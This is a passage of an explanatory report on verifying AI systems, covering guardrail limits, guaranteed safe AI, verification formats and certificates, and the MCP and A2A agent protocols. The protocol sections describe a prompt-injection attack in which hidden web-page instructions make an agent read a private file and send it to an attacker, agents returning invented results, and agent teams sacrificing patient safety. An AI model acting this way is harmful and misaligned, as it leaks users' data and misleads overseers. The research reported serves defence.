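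Vassilev's theorem can't imply that every set of guardrails can be bypassed. A simple counterexample is a system that accepts ten fixed questions, gives each a fixed answer that its owner has checked, and rejects everything else. The theorem applies to this system because the system blocks infinitely many prompts, but no prompt can get a forbidden answer out of it. A system this restrictive would be of little use as a chatbot, and the theorem doesn't establish how much more a secure system could do.

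Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, where the argument has a further gap. The search program has to contain the guardrails, because it needs to recognise forbidden prompts. Its size doesn't matter when prompts can be any length, since n can be as large as necessary, but with a limit, n can't usefully exceed the length of the longest prompt. A million tokens is about 4 million characters, or 4 megabytes, whereas a filter with a billion weights typically takes up 2 gigabytes. The search program would then be longer than any prompt, so the argument would no longer produce a contradiction.

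NIST's practical advice that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage from successful attacks is still good. The aim is to make attacks take too many resources. The case for this advice comes from experience. People can disguise a request in endless ways, and Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

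The result also doesn't affect limits on an agent's actions, such as a cap on its daily refunds, because enforcing them doesn't require recognising malicious prompts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts at any task. They wanted both the hardware that runs powerful AI and the machines it acts through to provably obey rules set by people. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser proven unable to make certain pathogens.

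David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a general framework called "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For DNA synthesis, the specification might require the risk of harmful use to stay below a conservative limit. ARIA's original gatekeeper plan followed the same approach.

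Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical guarantees would hold only for rough models of the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on landing software for NASA's Perseverance rover, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those numbers, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

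Living things are harder still to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation would also be missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain at the same detail would take a million times as much.

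Dickson also points out that a proof about a design doesn't show that the machine on your desk matches that design. Checking this would require inspecting the hardware for defects and hidden changes, which someone using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

Part of this criticism is aimed at a stronger claim than the proposals need. Proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body, because the machine only has to compare sequences. But this guarantee is much weaker, since it doesn't cover new pathogens or short, harmless-looking pieces that a buyer joins together later.

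Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe. This answers the halting problem well, and seL4 supports it. It is less convincing for the physical world. Omohundro argues that known physics already describes everything in ordinary life and that each branch of engineering has reliable models and design rules. But knowing the basic laws doesn't make their consequences computable. Engineers use different approximations for fluids, metals and electronics, and rely on experiments to find out where each one works.

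In the same exchange, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He said software should have no security holes and hardware should not leak secrets. That aim doesn't require proving that the AI itself will behave well.

Later evidence supports Omohundro on the effort proofs require. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and AI's work on Fermat's Last Theorem and existing software libraries suggests those experts were about right. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted it would help as much with world models and specifications before superintelligence arrived, by which time it would be too late.

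That doubt still looks reasonable. Most of Claude's software proofs used specifications from existing fuzz tests, and the vancomycin proof used a standard, simplified model of the body. ARIA has also begun with software and postponed its physical applications, although it did not cite the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason.

The claim that has held up best is that people can verify important software and put firm limits on what an AI may do through it. Guarantees about physical machines are weaker, because the proofs depend on measured assumptions and safety margins. No one has yet found a convincing way to prove that an AI will cause no harm through biology or persuasion, and no one has shown that proof is the only way to make AI controllable.

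Verification also favours defenders. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database would require a description of that database and of everything else the program might reach. The database's owner can instead prove once that no input from anyone will make it leak data, provided the proof's assumptions hold. But this protects only verified systems. Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous because older systems not designed for verification will stay in use and open to attack.

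## Can models, specifications and proofs be moved between tools?

Networks and specifications can already move between tools, because most verifiers read the same two file formats, ONNX and VNN-LIB. Proofs are harder to move because few verifiers produce proof certificates, and those that do use different formats. Anyone who receives a certificate also needs evidence that it is about the network they will use.

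Common formats are necessary because different people handle the same network. Engineers might train a drone's network in PyTorch, a software library, check it with a university's verifier and run it on the drone's computer. A regulator might then want to repeat the check with a second verifier. If each converts the network in their own way, the proof may apply to a different function from the one the drone computes.

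### ONNX stores the network

ONNX represents a network as a graph of operations, each of which passes its results on to later ones. The two-input network from the explanation of verifiers was

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

In ONNX, the network needs only three operations. The first multiplies the inputs by a table of weights to get x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the second applies ReLU to both, and the third adds the results. The file also contains the weights, the number of inputs and outputs, and the version of ONNX's operation list that the network uses.

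That version number matters because an operation's definition can change between versions. Version 13, for example, changed the default direction in which softmax normalises a table of numbers. A tool that applied the old rule to a new file could compute a different function without reporting an error.

ONNX also has no formal semantics, meaning an exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX but has not announced a release date, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). Until the group finishes, two tools can interpret the same file differently, and nobody can prove which is right.

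Exporting a network to ONNX can introduce errors too. George and colleagues point out that some exporters run the network once and record the operations they see. Suppose the drone's program treats dark images differently from bright ones, and the exporter runs it on a bright image. The ONNX file will then lack the steps for dark images, and a verifier could prove a property that the drone violates when images are dark.

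*Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards*, from the industry standards body OMG, argues that neither ONNX nor an alternative called NNEF captures enough for true portability. OMG has asked its members to propose a new format, starting with the convolutional networks common in image recognition. A new format would help verification mainly if it defined its operations exactly. Otherwise, verifiers would have to support another format with the same weakness.

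### VNN-LIB states the property

The earlier example asked whether y ≤ 2.5 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. After an opening line that gives the version of the language, the question looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
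(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

- The first line introduces a network and names it f.
- The second and third lines give it an input X made up of two numbers and an output Y made up of one. The word "real" tells the verifier that it may assume exact arithmetic.
- The next four lines keep both inputs between −1 and 1. Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is x₁ and X[1] is x₂.
- The last line is the opposite of the claim, because the file describes a counterexample.

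No input meets all five conditions, so a correct verifier answers "unsat", and the claim is proved.

Queries written this way are easy to get wrong. If the engineer wrote the claim itself in the last line, Y[0] ≤ 2.5, the verifier would quickly find an input that satisfies it and return "sat", which normally means that the property fails. Swapping the two limits on x₁ would be worse, because the result would look like a proof. No number is both at least 1 and at most −1, so the verifier would return "unsat" for any network.

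The query doesn't identify an ONNX file. The user supplies both when starting the verifier, so engineers can re-export the network without rewriting the query. But this query fits any network with two inputs and one output, so the result is of little use without a record of which network the verifier read.

### What version 2.0 added

Daggitt announced the current version of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025). The first version had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers ended up reading incompatible variants of it. That version also assumed a single network with one input and one output, each of which could be a list of numbers. To compare two networks, engineers had to merge them into one ONNX file, so they verified a file that nobody would run. CAISAR, a platform for specifying and checking properties of AI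 systems, automates this merging and builds parts of the specification into the merged file.

Version 2.0 can describe several networks in one query, including two copies of the same one. This would allow a stronger claim about the wildfire detector, whose proofs compared each fire only with its faintest version. A new query could pair a fire in the first copy with any brighter fire in the second, and the verifier would check whether the brighter fire can ever score lower. The keyword "equal-to" marks the copies as identical, so the verifier can reuse results from one for the other. Another keyword covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

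Queries can now also refer to values inside a network, and they must state what type of numbers they use. An engineer who writes "float32" instead of "real" is asking for a result that accounts for rounding. Many verifiers can't provide that, so Roy and colleagues kept "real", which explicitly permits a verifier to ignore rounding. The result may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

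The new version of VNN-LIB has a formal semantics, which its developers wrote in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX has no formal semantics, so they listed what any network format must define, including the function each network computes, and based VNN-LIB on that list. A query now has an exact meaning, provided that someone defines the network's meaning exactly.

Verifiers that follow the standard must also report which features they support. VNN-LIB's Solver Database collects these reports, so users can search for a verifier that handles their network.

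### What a certificate contains

A regulator who distrusts the verifier could run another one, but the second might share the first one's mistakes. A certificate allows a more direct check. In the method that *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced for the verifier Marabou, the certificate reproduces the tree of cases that the verifier worked through and gives a reason for closing each branch. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the tree could have three final branches:

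| Branch | Value of y | Why y cannot exceed 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 add up to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ | Twice x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 add up to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and then does the additions, using the multipliers in the certificate. The first branch also needs the rule that a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2.

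A proof checker still has to be correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* presents the first neural-network proof checker with a formally verified core. It uses exact arithmetic but doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers take, which limits it to small networks.

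A certificate also needs a format that other people's checkers can read. Two such formats, Alethe and LFSC, come from SMT solvers, which are general programs for solving problems that combine logic and arithmetic. Alethe has a fixed list of rules, and each step in a proof names the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on. One rule takes a list of inequalities and a multiplier for each, as in the table. LFSC lets a solver's developers define the rules in a separate file, so one checker can serve different solvers. Ammann lists both formats among the kinds of evidence that ARIA's toolkit should handle.

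*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the first neural network verifier to write its proofs in a standard SMT format. The verifier extends Marabou and produces Alethe proofs, which an independent program, Carcara, checks in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than the verifier, and users of other solvers also rely on it.

VNN-LIB has no certificate format yet, although its developers have received proposals for one. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) outlines a format that any verifier could use. The format uses exact fractions as multipliers and includes rules for combining small certificates into larger ones.

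### What certificates cost

Certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Much of this bulk is unnecessary. Marabou records every bound it works out, whether or not the final proof uses it. In the two-input example, it might record that h₁ ≤ 2, which none of the three branches needs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace each proof backwards and delete whatever it doesn't use. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, this reduced the average certificate from about 302,000 entries to 59,000 and the time to check it from 66 seconds to 9, but verification took 13% longer. It also prevented the verifier from running out of memory, which had happened on 57 of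 180 questions with 16 gigabytes available, and raised the number of answers from 123 to 151.

The PICID experiments used the same 180 questions, with a limit of 90 minutes each. The property holds in 135 of them. The times are averages over the true properties that every verifier managed to prove:

| Verifier | Properties reported as proved | Certificates that passed | Time to find the proof | Time to check it |
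|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing Alethe | 82 | 82 | 522 seconds | 395 seconds |
| PICID | 95 | 94 | 226 seconds | 114 seconds |
| PICID on 16 processor cores | 110 | 98 | 128 seconds | 288 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 49 seconds | 731 seconds |

NeuralSAT, the fastest of the four verifiers, left the most work for its checker. Its certificates omit many details, so the checker has to run a solver to fill them in. That solver rounds its numbers, which brings back one of the problems that certificates are meant to remove. All four were far slower than α,β-CROWN at the 2026 competition, but α,β-CROWN ran on faster hardware and produced no certificates. The methods that make modern verifiers fast are harder to certify. PICID doesn't use them, and the largest networks in its tests had 1,024 units.

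The certificates exposed problems with three answers that would otherwise have looked like ordinary proofs. Across four benchmarks, more than 99% of the PICID proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid, but two proofs about controllers failed the check. In the third case, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. Its proof contained a "hole", a step that PICID had marked as unproved, which showed where the error might be.

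PICID first simplifies the network and the query, and its certificate covers only the steps after that. A checker can therefore confirm that the resulting equations have no solution without confirming that they describe the network in the ONNX file. In one benchmark of sentence classifiers, simplification alone settled 46 queries, so PICID produced no certificates for them.

### TorchLean gives the network one meaning

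TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, avoids some of these conversions by using one definition of the network for everything. The definition is a graph, like an ONNX file, but Lean contains an exact account of what each supported operation does.

The same graph can then work with different kinds of values. With the inputs 1 and 0, the two-input network returns 2. With the interval from −1 to 1 for each input, it returns the interval from 0 to 4. With straight-line bounds, it gives y ≤ 3. Because all three results come from one graph, users can prove in Lean that the bounds contain every output. TorchLean can also take bounds from an outside verifier, but it checks them against the graph before accepting them.

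Lean also tracks the dimensions of every table of numbers and rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. Many ordinary machine learning bugs are mismatches of this kind. Others are harder to notice, such as a wrong rule for padding the edges of an image. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding rule is still valid, but for a different computation.

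The proof doesn't cover code on graphics processors or external programs such as PyTorch. Engineers who import a network trained in PyTorch can test whether the copy gives the same answers, but they can't prove that it does without a formal definition of PyTorch.

### Vehicle gives the specification one source

*Vehicle* (2024) addresses the same problem by focusing on the specification. Engineers think in units such as feet or kilograms, but networks often take rescaled numbers. In the aircraft example, 55,947.691 feet becomes 0.6 in the query given to the verifier. If an engineer makes a mistake in the conversion, any resulting proof will be valid but about the wrong distance.

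In Vehicle, the engineer writes the specification once, in the units of the problem. Vehicle translates it into a penalty for training, queries for Marabou, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in a larger proof. The first demonstration was a proof that a simple car controller stays on the road, though Vehicle's developers call the example a toy.

The training penalty measures how badly the network breaks the specification. If there are two conditions, the obvious choice is to penalise only the worse violation, but training then ignores the other one. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, combine violations a and b smoothly instead:

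(1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

As p grows, this approaches the larger of the two. With p = 1 and violations of 1 and 0.9, training gives them weights of 52% and 48%. The researchers trained small image classifiers with this penalty and checked them with Marabou through Vehicle. One specification required a classifier that mislabelled an item of clothing or footwear to at least choose a label from the correct group. This property held for 97% of test images, compared with 31% for the best earlier method. A demanding robustness property for handwritten digits held for only 46%, and this figure varied widely between training runs.

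Vehicle's weakest point is that the vancomycin proof assumes Marabou's answer is right. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for building certified checkers into languages such as Vehicle to remove this assumption. That looks achievable for small networks. The vancomycin network has 192 units, well within the range PICID has handled, and existing tools can translate some Alethe proofs into Rocq.

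### Is the proof about the system you received?

Suppose a hospital buys a neural network for drug dosing that comes with a certificate. Even a valid certificate may not apply to the network the hospital received, if the supplier retrained the network after producing the certificate or delivered the wrong file. Ammann describes this as a problem for any proof passed between organisations. The recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system it received, but the supplier may not want to reveal how that system works.

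A cryptographic hash solves part of the problem by turning a file of any size into a short code, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If the certificate includes the hash of the ONNX file, the hospital can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two hashes.

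A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The supplier signs the hashes of the network, the query and the certificate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the supplier signed exactly those files. Software developers already do this routinely. For example, the download page for the Solver Database's search program lists the program's hash and a signed record of the source code and automated process that produced the program. Neither the hash nor the signed record shows that the program works, since a supplier can also sign a faulty file.

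A hash identifies a file, so it changes if the supplier exports the same network again with different labels, even though the network still computes the same function. The hospital then can't tell from the hash alone whether the old proof still applies. Rounding can also make the same file behave differently on two machines, so the record has to include the software and hardware settings as well.

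A customer who uses a network over the internet has no file to hash. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a report identifying the program they loaded, an approach called confidential computing. The customer can compare that report with the certificate, but has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Proofs that keep the network secret

An Alethe proof starts with the equations of the network, so anyone who can check it can also read the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The supplier then proves that the network with those weights has the stated property. For the two-input network, a supplier could prove that y ≤ 3 without revealing that the weights are 1 and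 −1.

An early system of this kind, FairProof, works only for ReLU networks and lists every combination of active and inactive units in advance, so the work grows exponentially with network size. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, which proves local robustness without revealing the weights and was designed to scale better. The paper also reports that PANDA produces proofs faster than Azkaban, a system developed at about the same time, and that its proofs are much smaller.

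A supplier could give a zero-knowledge proof about one network and answer customers with another, unless it also proves that each answer came from the committed weights or uses a processor that reports what it loaded. The hidden calculation usually uses whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so rounding remains a concern. The proved statements also reveal some information, because a customer who learns how robust a network is around thousands of inputs learns something about where its answers change.

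The recipient also has to know what the numbers in the specification mean. The vancomycin proof covers adults who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms. VNN-LIB can express the limits 50 and 100 but has no field for the unit. If the hospital's software supplied weights in pounds, a 40-kilogram patient's weight would appear as 88. That number would be within the limits and the hashes and signatures would all match, but the proof would not cover that patient.

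## Do common protocols make AI agents more reliable?

Common protocols make AI agents much easier to connect and eliminate errors caused by messages the receiver can't read. They don't ensure that messages are true or that actions are sensible. In recent experiments, groups of agents that could exchange valid messages often did worse than a single agent doing the whole job.

An agent protocol is a set of rules for the messages that agents exchange with other software. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give work to another.

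### One request through each protocol

Suppose a delivery company's planning agent needs the speed limit on a road. A map company offers its database through an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it has and runs them on request. Without its headers and identifiers, the agent's request looks like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "speed_limit",
            "arguments": {"road": "A40"}}}
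```

The server looks up the road and returns the limit. If the server first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it replies that input is required, and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer attached. Since July 2026, every request has also carried the protocol version and the name of the program that sent it. Any copy of the server can therefore answer without a record of earlier requests, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

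MCP saves work the way a common file format does. Connecting 10 applications to 20 tools takes 30 pieces of software instead of 200 separate connectors.

Now suppose the company wants a haulage firm's agent to plan a whole route. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, follows a similar request through A2A:

1. The planning agent downloads the other agent's "card" from a fixed address on the haulage firm's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
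2. It sends a message asking for a route that avoids tolls.
3. The haulage agent opens a task with an identification number and reports its state, such as "submitted" or "working". It can pause the task to ask for more information.
4. It returns the route, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task "completed".

The planning agent never sees which tools or data the haulage agent used. This lets companies work together without revealing their methods, but it also prevents the customer from checking how the work was done.

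### Who runs the protocols

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. A2A joined MCP in the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August 2026 (AAIF, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

MCP's main software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The number of users is far lower, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. More than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps.

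In February 2026, NIST started an initiative to make agents interoperable and secure through industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives as the reason that adoption could stall without common ways to connect agents and confidence in their reliability. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. CAISI, the NIST centre that leads the initiative, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

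### The same format with a different meaning

The map server could reply with "speed_limit": 50, a valid message that the planning agent can read. If the map company means miles per hour but the agent assumes kilometres per hour, the agent will allow two hours for a 100-kilometre stretch that would take an hour and a quarter at the actual limit. The opposite mistake would be dangerous, because the agent could plan for a lorry to drive at 80 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h.

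Technical interoperability therefore requires shared meanings as well as valid messages. Naming the field "speed_limit_kmh" would solve this problem, but people have to agree on such names for every subject that agents deal with. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a project in nuclear regulation that had to add its own layer of regulatory meanings on top of A2A.

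The meanings of words are harder to define than units. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) relies on A2A for negotiation between agents and for settling conflicts, but notes that the A2A specification doesn't define either. Even the status "completed" only records that the haulage agent considers the task finished, so the route might still include a toll road.

Shared formats also need maintenance. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, changed how messages indicate their type, so older programs can't read them correctly. A request that doesn't state a version counts as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 returns a specific error. That error makes the mismatch obvious, but there is no comparable error when two agents use different units.

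### Building a proof from promises

Engineers can prove properties of connected systems with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, they specify what its output is guaranteed to be if its inputs meet certain conditions. They prove each guarantee separately, then check that every component's guaranteed output meets the conditions of the component that receives it.

Take two ordinary programs:

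- **The map database** assumes that the road is on its list. It guarantees to return the limit stored for that road, in kilometres per hour and greater than zero.
- **The calculator** assumes a length in kilometres and a speed in kilometres per hour that is greater than zero. It guarantees to return the length divided by the speed, in hours.

The database's guarantee covers everything the calculator assumes about the speed. So for any listed road of known length, the two programs together return the travel time at the stored limit. Nobody has to examine both programs at once, and the company can replace the database with any other that meets the same guarantee. If the new database guaranteed speeds in miles per hour instead, its guarantee would no longer match the calculator's assumption, and engineers would find the mistake before a lorry set off.

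This works because the database is ordinary software, so engineers can prove what it does, although they cannot prove that the stored limits match the signs on the road.

If an AI agent that finds speed limits by reading web pages replaced the database, tests might show that it is right 99% of the time. But the calculator needs a correct limit every time, and nobody can prove that the agent will supply one. A small program could reject any answer outside the range from 5 to 130. Engineers could then prove that the travel time is positive and finite, but not that it is correct.

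A better option is to ask for answers that are easy to check. If the agent proposes a route, an ordinary program can confirm that each road joins the next, that the map shows no tolls on any of them, and that the lengths add up. The proof then depends on the program and the map rather than on the agent. This check doesn't show that the route is the best one, and many tasks, such as giving advice, have no equivalent check.

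An agent's owner writes its A2A card, which contains claims about what the agent can do. Signing the card doesn't make those claims true.

### Twenty steps at 99%

When promises aren't available, engineers have to work with probabilities. If a job takes 20 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So nearly one job in five fails. For 99% of jobs to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

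A common protocol can raise the success rate by removing format errors. If those errors caused half the failures, removing them would let each step succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time.

The steps may not be independent. If one shared fault, such as a broken login service, caused every failure, all 20 steps would fail or succeed together, and the job would succeed 99% of the time, as often as a single step. If no two steps failed on the same job, it would succeed only 80% of the time. When every step has to work, the job therefore succeeds more often if the failures happen together.

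Common protocols make backups less reliable. Suppose three agents answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Checks also help less when the checker has most of the same blind spots as the agent. If a check after each step catches 90% of the errors and the agent then corrects them, the 20-step job succeeds 98% of the time. If shared blind spots mean the checker catches only 30%, the success rate falls to 87%.

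### Flaws in the protocols themselves

Two research teams have used formal methods to look for security flaws in agent protocols. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the text of the A2A specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They found 11 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit while obeying every rule, including the optional ones.

For example, A2A doesn't record who owns a conversation, so a logged-in customer could read another customer's conversation and add tasks to it. An agent could also advertise skills it doesn't have, receive confidential data and return invented results without the protocol producing an error. The search for such problems relied partly on a language model, and experts who reviewed its candidates rejected about a quarter. A2A's maintainers are working with the researchers on the most serious problems.

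Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and then combinations of them. They drew up 43 security requirements for the combinations and found that 30 were not met. Their main example is an attack that Snyk Labs had reported. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and an MCP server fetches it. The page contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, using another server to read a private file and then sending the contents to the attacker. Every message is valid, and each server does its job correctly.

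Nobody had guaranteed that text from the web would never lead an agent to read a private file. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol made anyone responsible for security where two systems meet, and they call for explicit contracts to cover those connections.

Many of the failures are failures to meet the researchers' own list of requirements, not breaches of a protocol's rules. The team explored sequences of at most 12 operations, which is enough to find flaws but not to prove that there are none. Newer versions of MCP and A2A have since replaced the ones they tested. Zheng and colleagues passed A2A on verifying agents' capabilities, whereas Lotfi and colleagues found no way to verify them.

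### When each user has an agent

Groups of agents also fail without an attacker. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up 77 situations in which several people wanted something from the same limited resource. In some runs one agent acted for everyone, and in others each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the four settings. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

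| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

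In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context, the text it was working from, only 47–67% of the time. In the other runs, the agent placed the order or booking before reading its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check in the MCP server that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without the check.

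But even with the request in context, agents honoured it only 56–68% of the time. More communication could also make things worse. In matched runs in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), although they could still share patient notes. Clearer instructions helped far more. Opus 5 teams reached 95%, well above the original single agent, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers.

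The researchers designed the situations to create conflict, so the results don't show how often teams fail in ordinary use. People from different companies also may not want to share a single agent that acts for everyone.

### When nobody checks the whole

Teams of agents with a shared goal have problems too, so competing users can't explain every failure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents communicated through MCP.

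In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

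Teams of agents sacrificed more patient safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Developers therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's ability or from its results on another task.

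Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing the program and in finding and fixing harm statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

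Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. The lower safety scores came with lower costs, so the teams weren't simply less competent. The study covers only Claude models.

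Other research has found mixed results. Paliskara and colleagues cite an experiment with 260 configurations in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. They also cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many agents produced by working together. None of this research compares agents on a common protocol with the same agents on custom connections. It shows that a working connection isn't enough to make agents reliable, but it doesn't show that the protocols cause the failures.

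### What a common protocol is worth

The clearest gain is that parts become replaceable. If the haulage firm's agent keeps making mistakes, the delivery company can switch to another that uses A2A without rebuilding its own software. It still has to test the new agent's routes, because an agent that uses A2A correctly can plan bad ones.

Shared tests are useful in a similarly limited way. Model Context Protocol reports that its official kit for the Ruby programming language passes all of MCP's conformance suite. This is good evidence that the kit handles messages correctly, but not that the tools behind it return correct answers.

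Common logs may matter more for safety. MCP requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so one gateway can record or block calls to many tools without reading the whole message. This makes it easier to put a runtime monitor between an agent and its tools. But Zheng and colleagues found that none of the five protocols guaranteed a complete record of what agents had done.

But every connection also gives an attacker another way in. An agent with ten tools has 90 possible routes by which information from one tool could affect the use of another, and each tool may have a different owner. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) warn in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* that traditional security isn't designed for systems that share data across so many organisations.

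A common protocol can also cause many systems to fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a breakdown on any day. If their systems are independent, about ten break down each day, and the others can take over some of their work. If they all depend on the same faulty component, the average is the same, but about once in 100 days all 1,000 break down together. Sharing a component also makes repairs easier, since one correction can protect everyone who installs it.

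For a single company, the balance of benefits and risks depends largely on how many tools it connects. Cutting an agent from ten tools to the three it needs reduces the possible routes between tools from 90 to six, and the company keeps the protocol's benefits for those three.

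## How do standards and regulators treat mathematical evidence?

Regulators can accept a mathematical proof as evidence about an AI system, but none of the main AI laws and standards requires one. Rules for ordinary software go further. Aviation authorities let developers replace some tests with proofs, and the highest level of an international computer-security standard requires a formally verified design.

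### How a voluntary document becomes binding

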